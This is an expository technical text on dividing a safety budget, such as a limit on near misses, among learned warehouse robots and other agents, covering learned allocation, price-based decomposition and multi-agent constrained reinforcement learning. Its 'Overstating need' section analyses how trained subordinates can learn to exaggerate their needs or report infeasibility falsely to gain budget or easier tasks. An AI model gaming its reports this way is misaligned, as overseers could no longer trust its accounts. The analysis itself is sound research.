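Theory gives some support for frequent updates in large groups. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2022) analyse a controller that updates its allocation with a linear program during a run of fixed length. For $N$ statistically identical subordinates, the controller's loss compared with the best policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, or $1/N$ if the problem meets a further technical condition. Like the bounds described earlier, these rates are of little use for two robots.

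Frequent updates become dangerous if each one restores the budget. In the two-time-scale model, $B$ is a limit per epoch, and nothing limits the total across epochs. If the planner applied "ten near misses" as an hourly limit, an eight-hour shift could have eighty. Local controllers that maximise reward within each hour gain nothing by leaving budget unused, so they may well use all of it.

The new shares should add up to at most $B$ minus everything spent since the start of the shift, however many epochs remain. This works better than dividing the limit by eight, which gives 1.25 near misses per hour. The robots can use only one of these, so they lose two of the ten over the shift. Dividing by eight also prevents them from using more budget in a busy hour, even if all the earlier hours were quiet.

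The same question comes up again when the shift ends. If ten near misses happen in the last half hour of one shift and ten more in the first half hour of the next, there are twenty within an hour, even though both shifts stay within the limit. If the same people are on the floor throughout, the operator may also want to limit near misses over any eight consecutive hours. Budget then becomes available again only as earlier near misses become more than eight hours old.

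## Can the controller learn how to divide the budget?

A controller that knows every value curve can compute the best split, but a warehouse planner rarely has those curves. It can instead learn from past shifts. Each subordinate has to learn to behave sensibly at whatever share it receives, and the controller has to learn an allocation policy, a rule that maps the current situation to a set of shares. Learning that policy depends on how the subordinates respond to their shares. If robot B drives the same way with a share of two as with a share of four, the controller can't learn what two extra near misses are worth to B.

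### Subordinates that accept any share

Ordinary constrained training produces a policy for one limit, so a robot trained with a share of five hasn't learned how to act with a share of two. A budget-conditioned policy takes the share as an input, along with what the robot senses. Boutilier and Lu computed such policies from known models. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), Carrara and colleagues showed how to learn them from experience.

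Their neural network takes a state and a budget, and predicts each action's future reward and cost separately. The policy then mixes at most two options so that the predicted average cost fits the budget, much like the coin toss at the junction described earlier. Each option includes a budget for the next step, which the network then takes as input.

The training data has to cover the whole range of budgets, so each training run starts with a budget drawn at random. Carrara and colleagues tested this in a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one. When the agent explored only to find reward, nearly all the data came from the risky corridor, and the policy did badly at low budgets. With random budgets, the data covered both corridors and the policy did well across the range.

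They also compared one budget-conditioned model with ten separately trained policies, each with its own fixed penalty on cost. The single model did almost as well, both in a simulated spoken dialogue and in simulated driving. In the driving task, a car could overtake slow traffic in the oncoming lane, and the cost was the proportion of time it spent there. With a budget of zero, the car still spent about a tenth of its time in that lane on average. Carrara and colleagues suggest that approximation errors made the network underestimate the cost.

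With many subordinates, errors like this add up. If ten cars have shares that sum to 1 and each exceeds its share by 0.1, their total cost is 2. The controller can partly correct for this by measuring the cost that each budget setting produces. But if a car's lowest setting produces a cost of 0.1, the controller can't bring that car's cost any lower.

### Shares that add up by construction

An allocation policy can have a form that makes it impossible to hand out too much. Let $R$ be the budget that remains after the controller has subtracted all costs so far and withdrawn all outstanding shares. For each of the $n$ subordinates, a neural network outputs a score $z_i$, which can be any number, and it outputs one more score $z_0$ for a reserve. The controller then sets

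$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}},\qquad b_i=w_i R.$$

The fractions are positive and sum to one, so the shares and the reserve add up to $R$, even if the network is untrained and its scores are random. If seven near misses are left and the fractions are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the reserve, A gets four, B gets two and the planner keeps one.

This limits the robots' shares, but not how many near misses they cause. Whether A has a fifth near miss depends on how A drives and who steps into its aisle. If both robots average 25% more than their shares, together they average 7.5 near misses, which is more than the seven that remained in the budget, including the reserve.

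If the robots have already exceeded the limit, $R$ and the shares are negative. The controller should then set every share to zero, but this helps only if the robots have learned how to behave at zero, which the car in the oncoming lane had not.

### Learning how much to spend each year

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) applies a learned allocation policy to sewer maintenance. The budget is $500,000 over five years, and spending must stay between $95,000 and $105,000 each year. A budget planner observes the condition of every area of the sewer network, the year and the fraction of the money left, then chooses how much to spend that year. The design reserves enough money to meet the minimum in later years.

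A maintenance planner then gives each area a priority score. A knapsack solver multiplies each score by the improvement that flushing the area's sewers would bring next year, and picks the areas that give the highest total within the year's budget. If the scores were all equal, the solver would maximise next year's condition, so it accounts for later years only through the learned scores.

The printed formula for the annual budget seems to contain a mistake. It takes the larger of the chosen amount and the most the city can spend while still covering later minimums. In the first year, that gives $120,000, which is above the annual cap. Taking the smaller of the two would work.

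Both planners learn from the same yearly reward, which is the network's condition the following year, rated from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failed). Two more neural networks estimate the long-run reward of the budget and the priorities taken together. The main baseline is deep Q-learning, which scores each affordable combination of areas separately.

| Areas | Affordable combinations per year | Average condition, deep Q-learning | Average condition, two-level method |
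|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.4744 | 1.4723 |
| 15 | 364 | 1.6629 | 1.5368 |
| 20 | 7,448 | 1.8128 | 1.5375 |

For ten areas, the best possible plan gives a condition of 1.4687. Deep Q-learning found this plan in 9 of 100 training runs. The two-level method never found it, but 86 of its runs ended at one slightly worse plan, with a condition of 1.4691. A non-learning search method averaged 1.4716, slightly better than the average for either learning method. The two-level method has a clear advantage only on the larger networks, where the baseline has to choose among hundreds or thousands of combinations.

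That advantage may have little to do with learning the annual budget. Annual spending can differ from $100,000 by at most 5%, so the budget planner has very little to decide. Fard and Yuan don't report results for the same maintenance planner with a fixed $100,000 each year, which would have been a useful comparison. Their budget planner also divides money between years for a single maintenance planner, so the experiment doesn't test dividing a budget among several learned subordinates.

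### A budget for each subgoal

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, the budget is a number of low-level steps. The tasks include choosing which people in a social network receive a message that then spreads at random, and planning a rewarding route under a travel budget.

The high-level planner uses a learned model of outcomes to search through possible sequences of subgoals, then selects one subgoal. A separate part of the network, the budget head, assigns a probability to every whole amount from zero to the remaining budget and samples one. The low-level policy pursues the subgoal until it finishes or uses up that amount. The budget head can't allocate more than remains, for much the same reason as the fractions above.

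It is trained on the reward earned while pursuing the subgoal plus the search's estimate of the value of the resulting situation. This discourages it from spending budget that would be worth more later.

An ablation that adds components one at a time isolates the effect of matching the budget to the subgoal. The table gives average rewards with standard errors over ten training runs, for networks of 500 points and a total budget of 70.

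| Version | Message spreading | Route planning |
|---|---|---|
| Budget does not depend on the subgoal | 309.5 ± 3.7 | 17.0 ± 2.0 |
| Budget depends on the subgoal | 314.7 ± 3.8 | 22.8 ± 1.1 |
| Full method, with an improved model of outcomes | 324.2 ± 2.4 | 31.6 ± 1.9 |

For message spreading, the gain from linking the budget to the subgoal is small enough that it could be due to chance. For route planning, the gain is about a third, or two and a half standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the link helps. Much of the full method's lead comes from the better model, not from the budget head.

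The baseline results are a reason for caution about learned allocation in general. WS-option, an earlier method, also learns how much budget to spend but doesn't choose subgoals. In all four message-spreading settings, it did worse than a simple heuristic called "average-score", which, its name suggests, spreads the budget evenly. On route planning, WS-option's reward fell from 17.0 to 13.0 when the total budget rose from 60 to 70. The best achievable reward never falls as the budget grows, so a drop like this points to a failure of learning. An operator can check for this problem by running a learned planner under several budget limits.

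The full method has only one low-level policy, which observes its subgoal but not its budget. It acts the same way with two steps left as with twenty, and the system stops it when the budget runs out. That works when the budget counts steps, but stopping a robot in the middle of a move may not be safe.

### Bargaining over a trip

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) comes closer to a controller with several subordinates. It trains a language model to plan trips on a fixed budget. A coordinator chooses the cities and the route, and a separate executor plans each day, including transport, hotels and meals. The executors work in parallel, and all the roles use one model with different prompts.

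Bui and colleagues describe a bargaining process in which the coordinator reallocates resources, but they state in their appendix that the system never redistributes the budget between days. An executor that can't complete the plan for its day returns a short message giving the type of problem and an estimate of any shortfall. The coordinator can then change the cities, the route or the means of transport, and the executors try again, for at most three rounds. In one example, eight people had $6,500 for three days, and the second day's executor failed to complete a plan. The coordinator replaced Baltimore with Salisbury, another city in Maryland, and the new plan met every requirement.

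The coordinator suggests an amount for each day, using fixed factors of 0.7 for the departure day and 0.5 for the return day. If a full day counts as 1, the two travel days of a seven-day trip together get about 19% of the money, but according to Bui and colleagues, they typically use 40–50% of it. The suggestions aren't binding, and a shared ledger is supposed to enforce only the total.

During training, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. The coordinator's reward weights the success of the whole trip at 0.8 and reading the request correctly at 0.2, and subtracts 0.1 for each bargaining round. An executor's reward weights the whole trip at 0.7 and its own day at 0.3, and adds 0.15 for running into a problem early. Overspending lowers the whole-trip part.

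On 1,000 test requests, the system met every requirement 52.7% of the time. A planner that used the same underlying model and training method but handled the days in sequence did so 44.0% of the time. Bui and colleagues also tested the system with individual parts removed, on 180 other requests.

| Version | Plans that met every requirement | Plans over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% | 4.1% |
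| No bargaining | 48.9% | 15.2% |
| No coordinator | 38.5% | 28.4% |

Without the coordinator, some plans overspent while others left much of the money unspent, and average use fell from 94% to 67% of the budget. Since the coordinator doesn't set binding budgets, it probably helped mainly by choosing trips the group could afford. On tight budgets, the full system picked an expensive city such as New York in 8.3% of cases, compared with 41.2% without the coordinator. A warehouse planner could do something similar by giving a robot a less risky job instead of a larger share of the safety budget.

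The paper's tables don't always agree, so these figures should be treated with some caution. For the full system, the successes listed by difficulty add up to 108 of the 180 requests, which is 60%, not 52.8%. The large differences in the table are more credible than the small ones.

All three designs divide money or steps. None of their experiments shows how well a learned controller would divide a safety budget among several learned subordinates.

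### Subordinates that change during training

If the subordinates are still learning, the planner's experience goes out of date. Suppose robot B is clumsy early in training and delivers little with a share of five, so the planner learns to give it a share of one. B then gets almost no practice with larger shares, so it may never become good enough to justify them, even if its true value curve is as high as A's.

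One way to avoid the moving target is to use the random budgets described above. The operator first trains each robot on the whole range of shares, then holds its policy fixed while the allocation policy learns. The operator has to repeat the second stage whenever a robot's policy changes.

When both levels train together, the upper level's records need to contain enough to stay accurate as the lower level changes. Fard and Yuan's method stores the annual budget and the priority scores together, so an old record still shows correctly what that combination led to. If the warehouse planner records only that B had a share of five and delivered six pallets, B may since have changed and deliver a different number with the same share. Fard and Yuan also set their budget planner's learning rate to a hundred times that of the maintenance planner. This may help the upper level keep up with a slowly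 changing lower level, though they don't give that as the reason.

In the subgoal method, the model predicts each subgoal's outcome under the amounts the budget head tends to choose. When those amounts change, the predictions are wrong until the model has learned from new data. Bui and colleagues train one shared model for all roles and report that using separate models for the coordinator and the executors lowered the success rate to 44.7%. They suggest that experience of planning individual days also improves the coordinator's choices. The executors still change when the model is shared, however, and they took longer to settle than the coordinator did.

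### Rare costs

An allocation policy has to learn how an agent's cost changes with its share of the budget, which is difficult when costs are rare. Suppose a larger share raises A's average from 10 near misses per shift to 12. If near misses occur independently, it takes about 22 shifts at each share for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the cost is instead injuries, which rise from an average of 0.010 per shift to 0.012, reaching the same ratio takes about 22,000 shifts at each share.

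Training that compares a few attempts has the same problem. Bui and colleagues use groups of four. If a serious incident happens in 1% of runs, about 96% of such groups contain no incident. The planner learns from those groups that larger shares bring more reward, but not which shares lead to an incident.

The usual way around this is to count something more frequent. For the simulated car, that was time in the oncoming lane rather than head-on collisions. The warehouse counts near misses instead of injuries, but the planner then learns to divide near misses, and fewer near misses may not mean fewer injuries. A robot that passes people at full speed with 51 centimetres to spare has no near misses under the half-metre rule, but it could still hurt someone who stumbles.

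### Overstating need

A subordinate rewarded only for its own task can gain by appearing to need more budget. In the earlier example of a mismeasured curve, the planner took B to be as productive as A and raised B's share from two near misses to five. B's deliveries rose from 8.5 pallets to 13.4, but A's fell from 33.9 to 26.8, which lowered the total. If the planner relies on B's own report of its curve, B can benefit from this mistake without having any concept of lying. If larger reports lead to larger shares, and larger shares to more reward, ordinary training will tend to produce larger reports.

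Rewarding every robot for the total removes this incentive, because B's report would then lower B's own reward. Mixed rewards remove only part of it. If B's reward weighted the total at 0.7 and B's own pallets at 0.3, the weights HiMAP-Travel uses for the whole trip and the single day, B would do best with a share of about 3.4, and the total would fall by only half a pallet. However, rewarding B for the total makes it harder for B to tell how much its own driving contributed.

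HiMAP-Travel has an incentive of this kind. Its bonus for early problems applies when an executor runs into a violation or repeated errors within its first few tool calls. With the bonus, 73.2% of infeasibility reports came within the first five calls, versus 40.8% without it, and each extra bargaining round took about a third less time. Bui and colleagues treat this as better detection, but they don't report how many of the days reported as infeasible were actually feasible. An executor can't get a larger budget by reporting a problem, but it may get an easier city.

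None of the experiments described here tests whether learned subordinates overstate their need to get a larger share. Fard and Yuan's method and the subgoal planner each have only one subordinate, so there is no other subordinate to take budget from, and Bui and colleagues don't test for false reports. The reward gives subordinates an incentive to overstate their need, but how strongly it affects learned agents in practice is an open question.

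The planner can reduce the risk by measuring need instead of asking about it. On some shifts it can assign shares at random, then estimate each value curve from its own records of deliveries and near misses. B can then make extra budget look more valuable only by delivering less when its share is small, which lowers its reward on those shifts. B could still gain overall if its training reward also covers later shifts with larger shares. If B trains on one shift at a time with a fixed share, it gains nothing by delivering less. Moving budget during a shift restores the incentive, because what B does in the morning can then affect its share in the afternoon.

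## Can a price on cost replace a split?

The planner can charge both robots the same price, the multiplier, for every near miss instead of telling each robot how many it may cause. Each robot then decides how many near misses are worth the price, and the planner raises the price while the total is too high. The planner needs less information to do this than to choose a good split, because it only has to count near misses. But the price limits the total only once it reaches the right level, and in some problems no such level exists.

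### Charging every subordinate the same price

The method is called dual decomposition. It starts from the division problem, in which the planner maximises the sum of the value curves while the shares add up to at most $B$. The planner drops the limit and instead charges $\lambda$ pallets for each unit above $B$, with a refund for each unit below it. The new objective is

$$\sum_i V_i(b_i)-\lambda\Big(\sum_i b_i-B\Big)=\sum_i\big[V_i(b_i)-\lambda b_i\big]+\lambda B.$$

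Only the limit connected the robots, so each bracket now contains one robot's choice and each robot can solve its own problem. Robot A maximises $12\sqrt b-\lambda b$. It keeps using budget until the next unit adds only $\lambda$ pallets, at $b_A=36/\lambda^2$. Robot B stops at $b_B=9/\lambda^2$, so the total demand is $45/\lambda^2$.

Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the new objective at a given price. In the example,

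$$g(\lambda)=\frac{45}{\lambda}+10\lambda.$$

At every price, $g$ is at least as large as the best total that respects the limit, because the price term never lowers the total of a plan within the limit and may raise it. The lowest value of $g$ is therefore the tightest bound the method can give. In this example, $g$ is lowest at $\lambda=\sqrt{4.5}\approx 2.12$, where it equals 42.43 pallets, the same total that the best split delivers. The difference between the lowest value of $g$ and the best total is called the duality gap, and here it is zero.

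The slope of $g$ is $B$ minus the total demand, so the planner can search for the lowest point without knowing either curve. After each round it updates the price to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\Big(\sum_i b_i-B\Big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With a starting price of 1.5 and a step of 0.05, the robots first average 20 near misses, then 11.25, 10.58 and 10.29. The excess shrinks by about half in each later round but never quite disappears, so every round breaches the limit.

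Each near miss above the limit raises the price by 0.05, and the price has to rise by 0.62, so the robots exceed the limit by a total of 12.4 near misses before the price settles. A planner that starts at a price of 3 approaches the limit from below, with totals of 5, 5.95 and 6.93 in the first three rounds, and leaves a total of 17.6 allowed near misses unused. The step also has to be small enough to keep the total from overshooting the limit. With a step of 0.2, the price would drop from 3 to 2, and the second total would be 11.25.

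If the planner searches for the price in a simulator, the excess harms nobody. Ono and Williams's market-based method and the WALRIS method for navigating agents both settle on a price before any agent moves. Many other uses of prices can tolerate a temporary excess. Palomar, in lecture slides on network optimisation, describes the Internet's TCP congestion control as an approximate distributed algorithm of this kind. When a network briefly receives too much traffic, it can drop some packets and the senders can resend them, but a near miss in a warehouse can't be undone.

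### Adjusting the shares directly

Primal decomposition keeps the split and improves it step by step. Each robot reports the slope of its value curve at its current share, and the planner moves budget towards the steeper curve:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+\eta\big(V_i'(b_i)-\bar V'\big),$$

where $\bar V'$ is the average slope. The changes add up to zero, so the shares add up to ten in every round. The table compares the two methods, with a step of 2 for the shares.

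| Round | Price | Total at that price | Shares of A and B | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 20.00 | 5.00 and 5.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 11.25 | 6.34 and 3.66 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 10.58 | 7.16 and 2.84 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 10.29 | 7.62 and 2.38 | 10 |

With the shares from the fourth round, the robots deliver 42.38 pallets, almost as many as with the best split. The planner could stop after any round and still have a valid split, but stopping the price method early leaves the robots over the limit.

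Primal decomposition needs more information from the robots, because each must report how much it would gain from a little more budget. A robot that learns to stay within its share by adjusting a private price on near misses already has this number, since the price settles at the slope of its curve. Dual decomposition needs only a count of each robot's near misses, which is easier to check than a reported slope.

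The planner can also use a price to find a split and then enforce it. Boyd, in lecture slides on decomposition, suggests fixing the allocation when the price alone doesn't lead to a consistent plan. In the first round above, A's demand is 16 near misses and B's is 4. Halving both gives 8 and 2, which is the best split, so one round is enough. Scaling demands down to fit the budget gives a valid split for any curves, but it gives exactly the best split here only because the two curves have the same shape.

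The alternating direction method of multipliers combines a price with a flexible share. Boyd, in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, presents it as a robust way for many devices to solve a large problem together by exchanging small messages. In the form that suits a shared budget, robot $i$ maximises

$$V_i(b_i)-\lambda b_i-\frac{\rho}{2}(b_i-t_i)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is its previous choice minus an equal part of the previous excess, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the last term pulls the robot towards $t_i$. The targets add up to the limit, but the robots may miss them, so the total can still be too high until the method converges.

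### When the value curves change

Suppose the planner has settled on a price of 2.12, and then a large order doubles A's value curve to $24\sqrt b$. At the old price, A now uses 32 near misses instead of 8 and the total rises from 10 to 34, whereas with a share A would still use 8.

The split of eight and two is also out of date, but keeping it does much less damage than keeping the outdated price, which more than triples the near misses. With the old split, the agents deliver 76.4 pallets, about 2% fewer than the 78.2 they deliver with the new best split of 9.41 and 0.59.

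A fixed weight on cost in a robot's reward is a price that never changes, so it has the same weakness. An adapted multiplier eventually corrects the total, but with a step of 0.05, the robots would cause about 36 too many near misses while the planner raised the price from 2.12 to 3.91.

Prices do better when needs change in opposite directions. If A and B swapped value curves, the old price of 2.12 would lead them to swap their numbers of near misses. They would still average ten near misses between them and deliver 42.43 pallets, without any message from the planner. Under the old shares, they would deliver only 33.94. In a large group of robots whose needs vary independently, many changes partly cancel out, so a price can shift budget between robots without changing the total much. A rush of orders that affects every robot at once is dangerous because the changes don't cancel out.

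### Choices that no price can separate

The price can also settle while the total keeps changing. Suppose each robot gains exactly 2 pallets from every near miss, up to eight near misses. Both robots then use eight at any price below 2, for a total of 16, and none at any price above 2. If the planner takes smaller and smaller steps, the price converges to 2, but the total keeps jumping between 0 and 16. Boyd warns of this mismatch between supply and demand, and says that it goes away when the functions are strictly convex, which here means value curves without straight pieces. Similarly, Davenport and Romberg say in lecture notes on optimisation that the best price leads directly to the best plan if only one plan is best at that price. The square-root curves meet this condition, but the curves made of straight pieces in the earlier sections don't.

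With straight value curves, the planner can at least fix a sensible split, such as five near misses each. Indivisible choices are harder. Suppose two identical workers can each either do nothing or cause eight near misses and earn 10 pallets. The limit is again ten, so exactly one of them should work, which a split of eight and zero achieves. But the workers respond to any price in the same way:

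- Below 1.25 pallets per near miss, both work, and the total is 16.
- Above 1.25, neither works, and the total is 0.
- At exactly 1.25, each worker is indifferent, so the price gives neither of them a reason to work or to stay idle.

No price makes exactly one of them work. The lowest value of $g$ is 12.5 pallets, but the workers can earn only 10 without randomising, so the duality gap is 2.5.

Coin tosses close this gap on average. If each worker independently works with probability 0.625, they average ten near misses and 12.5 pallets, but both work in 39% of runs, and those runs have 16 near misses. With a shared coin, the planner can keep the same averages while having both work in only 25% of runs and one work in the rest. No arrangement that averages 12.5 pallets can exceed ten near misses less often, because the extra reward comes entirely from runs that exceed ten.

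### Subordinates that need each other

For learned policies, the effect of using a price depends on whether one program chooses all the movements or the robots choose independently. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that using a price loses nothing for a single policy under expected-cost limits, even though the learning problem isn't convex. The loss is also small for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy. The result covers a central program that picks every robot's movement, because that program can use a single random draw for the whole group.

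Robots that act independently also lose nothing if they affect each other only through the limit. Gagrani and Nayyar (2020), in *Weakly Coupled Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Borel Spaces*, study agents whose states evolve separately and whose combined long-run average cost must stay below a limit. In one example, two air conditioners share a power supply, and the limit is on energy. They show that separate agents can do as well as a central controller that knows everything. Each agent needs only a fixed rule that maps its own state to the probability of each action, and a linear program finds all the rules together. The proof assumes known models and some technical conditions on the costs.

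The gap reappears when the robots have to work together. Suppose a heavy crate needs both robots, and moving it is worth 10 pallets. Each robot that drives to the crate causes 10 near misses, whether or not the other one comes, and the limit is an average of 10 near misses per shift. If a shared coin sends both robots on half of all shifts, they average 10 near misses and 5 pallets. If they toss separate coins and go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they average $10(p+q)$ near misses and $10pq$ pallets. Their best choice within the limit is $p=q=\tfrac12$, which averages 2.5 pallets.

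No price produces this solution. At 0.5 pallets per near miss, two plans tie for best, one where both robots always go and one where neither ever goes. Below that price both always go, and above it neither ever goes. The lowest value of $g$ is 5 pallets, but independent robots can achieve only 2.5.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cooperative learning with separate policies can have a duality gap. They trace the gap to a quadratic condition that independent choices impose on how often the agents visit each state and take each joint action, like the product $pq$ in the crate example. As an alternative, they propose a decentralised algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly. In their numerical examples, neither approach always beats the other.

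Two earlier papers appear to contradict this. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves that there is no duality gap when cooperative agents each observe only part of their surroundings and the limits are on expected discounted cost. A follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), uses this result to build a learning method in which a central supervisor knows all the quantities during training.

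The proofs use a minimax theorem, which requires a convex set of policies, meaning roughly that the average of any two allowed plans must also be allowed. In the crate example, averaging "both go" and "neither goes" gives a coordinated plan that robots flipping separate coins can't carry out. The crate problem seems to fit the setting of the two papers if it arises only once and the robots observe nothing in common. Their result is therefore hard to accept for that case unless the robots can coordinate their random choices.

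A shared random number would usually be easy to provide. Robots that face the same job on every shift could manage without one by going together on every second shift. They would then average 10 near misses and 5 pallets per shift, but every second shift would have 20 near misses.

### Learning a common price without a planner

The robots can also work out the price among themselves. In the method of Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, each agent keeps its own estimate of the common multiplier. All agents observe the full state and everyone's actions, but each observes only its own costs. At every step, an agent does the following:

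1. It adds its own cost, weighted by its estimate of the price, to its ordinary objective.
2. It updates its prediction of the group's long-run cost and averages the prediction's parameters with those of its neighbours.
3. It adjusts its policy in the direction that the prediction favours.
4. It averages its price estimate with its neighbours' estimates, then raises the result if its own average cost is above the limit per agent and lowers it otherwise.

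If two robots share a limit of ten near misses, each robot's share is five. When A averages eight and B averages two, A keeps raising its estimate of the common price by three steps while B lowers its own by three. These changes cancel out when the robots average their estimates, so the price stays the same. This is correct because their total is exactly ten.

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' price estimates agree in the long run with probability one. They assume that the agents can reach each other through the network on average, and that the averaging gives every agent equal influence overall. Predictions must change fastest, policies more slowly and prices most slowly. They also assume finitely many states, bounded costs, policies that give every action positive probability, and a single set of policies for each set of price estimates. Finally, some policy must meet the limits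 with room to spare, though the paper prints the inequality for this condition the wrong way round.

A second theorem states that the common estimate converges to an equilibrium, but its proof seems to contain a mistake. It treats the effect of averaging with neighbours as negligible in the long run, although this averaging balances A's increases against B's decreases. At the equilibrium it describes, each robot would have to average five near misses separately, unless the price is at the edge of its permitted range. A and B can't both average five at the same price, because A always has four times as many near misses as B. Averaging the updates across the robots before taking the limit would give the intended condition on their combined cost, so the theorem may be repairable.

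Kahe and Kebriaei also state that all limits hold if the final price lies strictly inside the permitted range. An operator can therefore check whether the price stopped at its ceiling. If it did, the robots may still be over the limit, because the ceiling kept the price from rising further.

Their bound on the loss of performance is much less useful. It adds errors from the policies and the duality gap to the largest value the multiplier could need. All costs lie between 0 and 1, so that value is at least 1. When the final policy exactly meets its limit, the worst possible loss is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

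The experiment tests a market constraint rather than a safety one. Five simulated firms choose how much to produce, and the average market price must stay below 3.75. The firms' multiplier estimates converge to a common value, and the constraint violation stays near zero in the reported plot. Kahe and Kebriaei don't compare the method with any other, so the test shows that it can work in one small market but not whether it works better than a central price.

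### Sharing prices only with neighbours

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which each agent has its own limit and multiplier. The budget is already divided, and the method does not move any of it between agents. An agent still needs to know the others' multipliers because its actions affect their costs. For example, if agent A's route pushes people into agent B's aisle, A should take B's multiplier into account.

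Dai and colleagues regard multipliers and policy parameters as sensitive because they may reveal private information about an agent. Each agent therefore sends its true values only to its immediate neighbours, and it estimates the values of more distant agents from messages its neighbours pass along. An agent's policy can depend on the states and policy parameters of other agents within a chosen distance. When an agent updates its policy, it counts only the rewards and costs of agents within a somewhat larger distance.

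They prove three results, which assume bounded rewards, policies that keep exploring every state and action, and a communication network that repeatedly links all the agents:

- The error from ignoring distant agents shrinks exponentially as the agents take in information from further away.
- Each agent's estimates of the others' multipliers and policy parameters converge to the true values.
- With high probability, at least one training round produces policies that small changes can barely improve at the current prices, apart from an error due to the ignored agents.

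The third result doesn't establish that any agent meets its limit, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because policies can be nearly optimal at the current prices while those prices are still too low. The first result also gives little numerical assurance in their experiment. With their settings, the distance factor is 0.81, and it multiplies a constant in the hundreds of thousands.

The evidence that agents meet their limits therefore comes from simulation. Dai and colleagues tested 25 agents that send data packets through 16 wireless access points. A packet gets through only if no other agent uses the same access point at the same time, and even then only with probability 0.8. Each agent may transmit in roughly 36% of time slots, with earlier slots counting more. This budget limits transmissions, and an agent knows in advance that each one uses one unit.

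Over 16 training runs, the method delivered more packets than two alternatives, independent policies and MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three started over the budget, like the robots at a price of 1.5. The new method got within the budget first and ended furthest below it. However, the plot shows the average over all agents, and the limits apply to each agent separately, so some agents could be over their limits while others bring the average down.

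### What a learned price enforces

Even when training with a price succeeds, it may enforce a weaker limit than the operator expects. Tabas and colleagues explain that the price stops changing only if the expected discounted cost equals its threshold, or if that cost is below the threshold and the price is zero. Training therefore limits an average that gives early steps more weight.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 20 steps of a run receive about 64% of the weight. If a robot makes one decision per second, the limit mostly covers the first 20 seconds of its shift. The robot could meet the limit by driving carefully at first and recklessly later. A designer can avoid this by using a discount factor much closer to 1, or no discounting if the shift has a fixed length.

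Tabas and colleagues show that the same training method can enforce other limits if the designer changes what the agents pay for. Suppose $C$ measures how far the system is outside its safe region. For a chance constraint, the penalty at each step is

$$\mathbf 1[C\ge\alpha]-\delta,$$

where the first term is 1 if $C$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. When the average penalty is at most zero, the probability of reaching the threshold is at most $\delta$. To limit severity, the designer replaces the first term with the amount by which $C$ exceeds $\alpha$. If that amount averages at most 0.2 above a threshold of 3, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is at most $3+0.2/0.1=5$.

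These probabilities refer to time steps, again with more weight on early ones. With $\delta=0.1$, a robot could spend a tenth of every run outside the safe region and still satisfy the constraint, even though every run would contain a violation. As written, the version for several limits mistakenly counts a violation only when the system breaks all of them at once. To limit the probability that the system breaks any of them, the designer has to count every step at which it breaks at least one.

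A changing price also makes training harder, because a robot that has learned to predict its reward after penalties has to relearn the prediction every time the price changes. Tabas and colleagues have each agent predict reward and cost separately, then combine the two using the current price. In the warehouse, a robot would predict its pallets and near misses separately, and both predictions would remain useful when the price of a near miss rose.

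They tested both changes on two simulated agents that had to approach targets outside the region where their joint position was safe. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.1, the agents reached a safe policy faster with the chance-constraint penalty than with the usual one. Separate predictions also made the policies safer throughout training. In the severity test, the usual penalty led the agents to give up reward to reduce risk further than the limit required. These results come from five training runs in one small environment.

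An operator who cares about the total per shift could charge a penalty of 1 for every shift with more than ten near misses. This would target the right event, but the planner could no longer charge each robot separately for what it did, which is what made prices convenient. If A and B each cause six near misses, the penalty applies, although neither robot's six would have triggered it alone. Both robots therefore have to learn from a penalty that depends on their combined total. Tabas and colleagues leave open how to keep one agent from giving up much more than another.

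## When agents cause a cost together, who should bear it?

A penalty for each near miss works when the planner can attribute it to one agent. Suppose three warehouse robots carry a long load together and one end strikes a wall. The planner can count one collision, but it can't divide it among the robots, because the load's position depends on all three. Two of them may have pushed correctly while the third should have steered away, or all three may have turned slightly too late.

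The planner can still give all three robots the same penalty. The size of the penalty determines how strongly the team has to change, but not which robot should change. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives a similar example. To get the load past an obstacle, one robot should push it sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the load stops moving.

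### Changing one agent at a time

An earlier approach keeps the agents' changes compatible without dividing a common cost. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) give each agent its own cost and limit. The agents still affect each other, because a change in robot A's driving changes the situations robot B meets. Gu and colleagues prove that B's expected cost after an update is at most its old cost, plus the estimated effect of B's own change, plus an allowance that grows with how far every agent's policy has moved.

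In the MACPO algorithm, agents update one after another in random order. Each agent picks an update that improves the common reward and keeps its own cost below its limit minus an allowance for the updates earlier agents have made. Later agents therefore have less room to change, and the random order spreads this disadvantage among the agents over many rounds.

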